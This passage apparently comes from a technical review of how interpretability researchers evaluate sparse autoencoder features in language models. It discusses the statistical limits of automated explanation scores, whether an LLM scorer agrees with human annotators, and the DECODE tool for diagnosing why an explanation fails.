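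These results count against using the score to test whether the model learned a concept. An individual explanation can still be accurate, because it describes only the pattern, not how the pattern arose. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three restricted versions on the same data as any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each measure. For a single feature, a score of 0.75 is weak evidence of learning if nearly a third of features with random encoders score above 0.7.

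The gap still wouldn't show that the model uses a particular feature, and a high score wouldn't show that another SAE would find it. Chanin cites a separate 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A feature that appears in only one SAE may still be meaningful, since there may be several reasonable ways to divide up the same activity. But it would be a mistake to treat a list of well-explained features as the list of concepts in the model.

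### Comparing SAEs by their average score

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to test whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 features, and counted how many of the known directions each one recovered.

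When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all among the most common. An SAE can therefore rebuild activity fairly well from mostly wrong features. The artificial directions have no meaning in language, so nobody could write explanations of them and check whether SAEs with more correct features get higher explanation scores. Chanin's tests on artificial data had to leave out the automated score for the same reason.

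What Chanin could measure is how consistently the score separates SAEs. Repeating SAEBench's test five times on one SAE, with different random choices each time, gave an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation s of 0.004. For two SAEs tested once each, the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level is then

$$\Delta_{\min} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

where t is the cutoff from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. This comes to about 0.016, so scores of 0.84 and 0.85 don't show that one SAE is better.

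That threshold covers only the noise in the test, but the score also fluctuates as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and saved 28 checkpoints of each. The score rose with training, as a measure of quality should, but the spread between the SAEs' averages was only 1.8 times the typical fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error and between 5.4 and 6.6 for the best probing test.

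If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 1.8 means that one checkpoint would put a random pair of SAEs in the right order about 84% of the time. Chanin compares picking a winner from one checkpoint to a coin flip when the ratio is this low, which seems too pessimistic. But Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once, so the ratio leaves out differences between training runs of the same design.

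In a second experiment, which included those differences, Chanin trained four closely related variants from three random starting points each. Only 16% of the variance in the automated score came from the choice of variant, against 11% from the starting point and 72% from fluctuations between checkpoints. By chance alone, the variants' share would exceed 10% only about 2% of the time, so there is some evidence that the variants really differ. But the highest-scoring variant was not the same for all three starting points. Researchers who train each variant once and choose by explanation score could easily choose the wrong one.

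Even a precise average can hide serious faults. In *C²R*, Jin and colleagues trained SAEs of several designs five times each and measured feature absorption, which leaves gaps in general features. These are the averages for four designs:

| Design | Automated score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.931 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.930 | 0.082 |
| C²R | 0.931 | 0.066 |
| Matryoshka | 0.931 | 0.036 |

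Absorption varies more than fivefold while the automated scores are almost identical, probably because few test texts can reveal the exceptions. If a feature for words starting with "s" doesn't activate on "short" or "small", the test can detect this only with a text that contains one of those words and no word that activates the feature. Randomly chosen texts that don't activate the feature will rarely contain either word, so the explanation "words starting with s" can score well despite the gaps.

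### Agreement between the scorer and people

Using a language model as the judge is another possible weakness. *C²R* reports a 97.3% match between GPT-5 mini and people, with a range of 96.7% to 97.8% across the three annotators, which seems reassuring. The annotators wrote their own explanations of the 30 features before judging 15 new texts for each, so the match rate covers both writing an explanation and applying it.

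A match rate like this can be misleading if most answers are "silent". Suppose that a feature fires on 2 texts out of 100. A person finds both, and a scorer answers "silent" every time. They agree on 98% of the texts, although the scorer has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge answered at random but kept their own proportion of each answer. In this example, p_o and p_e are both 0.98, so κ is 0.

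In *C²R*, though, the scorer and the annotators did judge the texts in much the same way, even allowing for the silent answers. In the paper's sample test, 5 of the 15 texts clearly fit the explanation, which is about round or circular shapes. If a third of all answers were "active", p_e would be (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 0.56, and κ would be about 0.94. Even if only one answer in 15 were "active", κ would be about 0.78.

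The scorer and the annotators agreed less about which features had the best explanations. The correlation between scores based on the scorer's answers and scores based on an annotator's was 0.63, 0.74 or 0.86, depending on the annotator. This can happen even when nearly all the individual answers match. A mismatch of 2.7% is about 12 of an annotator's 450 answers. Each one changes a feature's score by 1/15, or 0.067, and 12 such changes among 30 features can easily reorder them if most scores are high. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 30 features. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

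Agreement with people also doesn't mean that either is right about the feature. In the full evaluation, GPT-5 mini's predictions were wrong on nearly 8% of texts for the two SAE designs in the user study. The annotators disagreed with it on only 2.7% of texts, so if the study's 30 features were typical, they made at least five of every eight of its mistakes too. The scorer's predictions from an explanation are much like a person's, including the errors when the explanation is wrong or the feature has unexpected exceptions.

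One of the printed test texts shows how this could happen. It mentions "the eleventh round of" what is apparently a racing series. Given an explanation that the feature responds to round shapes, a careful reader would predict that it does not activate on this text, and so should a good scorer. If the feature responds to the word "round" in any sense, both would be wrong, and comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

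### Deciding what is at fault

The score doesn't show why an explanation fails. DECODE, the visual tool by Kim and colleagues, helps researchers find the cause by assigning each feature to one of five categories.

| Category | What the researcher finds | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The explanation matches the pattern in the activating texts | Nothing |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | The SAE |
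| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | The SAE |
| Missed syntax | The texts share a surface pattern, such as part of a word, that the explanation leaves out | The explainer |
| Missed context | The texts share a topic, field or tone that the explanation leaves out | The explainer |

The first of the researcher's three questions is whether two features with similar decoder directions split a concept arbitrarily, which can't be seen from one feature alone. For example, one feature fired on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation was accurate on its own, and an expert found the problem only by comparing the activating texts side by side.

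The researcher then checks whether the explanation matches the activating texts. If it doesn't, the researcher looks for a pattern that the explanation missed. The problem is probably in the explainer if the texts share such a pattern, and in the SAE if they share none.

Three experts tried DECODE, each spending about two hours on features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The program then extended their judgements to the whole SAE, counting 45–51% of the features as well explained and 43–46% as noisy. Better prompts would therefore not fix most of the failures. The experts disagreed much more about the explainer's mistakes. One expert's results included 70 cases of missed syntax, and another's included 1,187.

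These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own judgements had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged across the five categories, but the program's extensions of them had only 0.23 to 0.29. Some of the noisy features may also have a clear effect on the output, like the feature described earlier that promotes words about reputation but fires in varied places. DECODE has no category for such features, or for features with several distinct meanings.

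Sorting the features by score alone identified only 10% of the noisy ones and classified 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts' results identified 67–87%. The comparison favored the experts because the sorting rule accepted any average score above 0.35, although the paper gives 0.5 as the score expected from guessing. A stricter cutoff would probably have rejected more noisy features, along with some good ones.

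The order in which the experts read the material also affected their judgements. One expert read the explanations before the activating texts and later had to reverse three decisions. In one case, the explanations led the expert to look for the word "missing", and the expert rejected them after finding few matches. On a closer look, the texts expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The other two experts formed a view from the texts first and did not have this problem, so any manual check should start with the activating texts.

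DECODE has no category for a faulty scorer, and the experts mostly trusted their own reading over the scores. A researcher can still look for scorer errors by combining the manual check with a test that uses no explanation. In one such test, Paulo and Belrose tried to pick out the passage that didn't activate a feature. FADE's four scores separate some of the same causes automatically, but they also depend on a language model's ratings.

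| Can people pick out the odd passage? | Does the explanation match the texts, including near misses? | Score | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Low | The scorer |
| Yes | No | Low | The explainer |
| Yes | No | High | The explainer, with a test that is too easy |
| No | No | Low | The feature, or passages too short to show its pattern |

The first row is the easiest to overlook, because people naturally respond to a low score by rewriting the explanation. It probably applies to the expert's explanation covering "so far", "thus far" and "to date", which scored far below "The phrase 'so far'". Trying a second scorer on the same texts would be a better first step than changing the wording.
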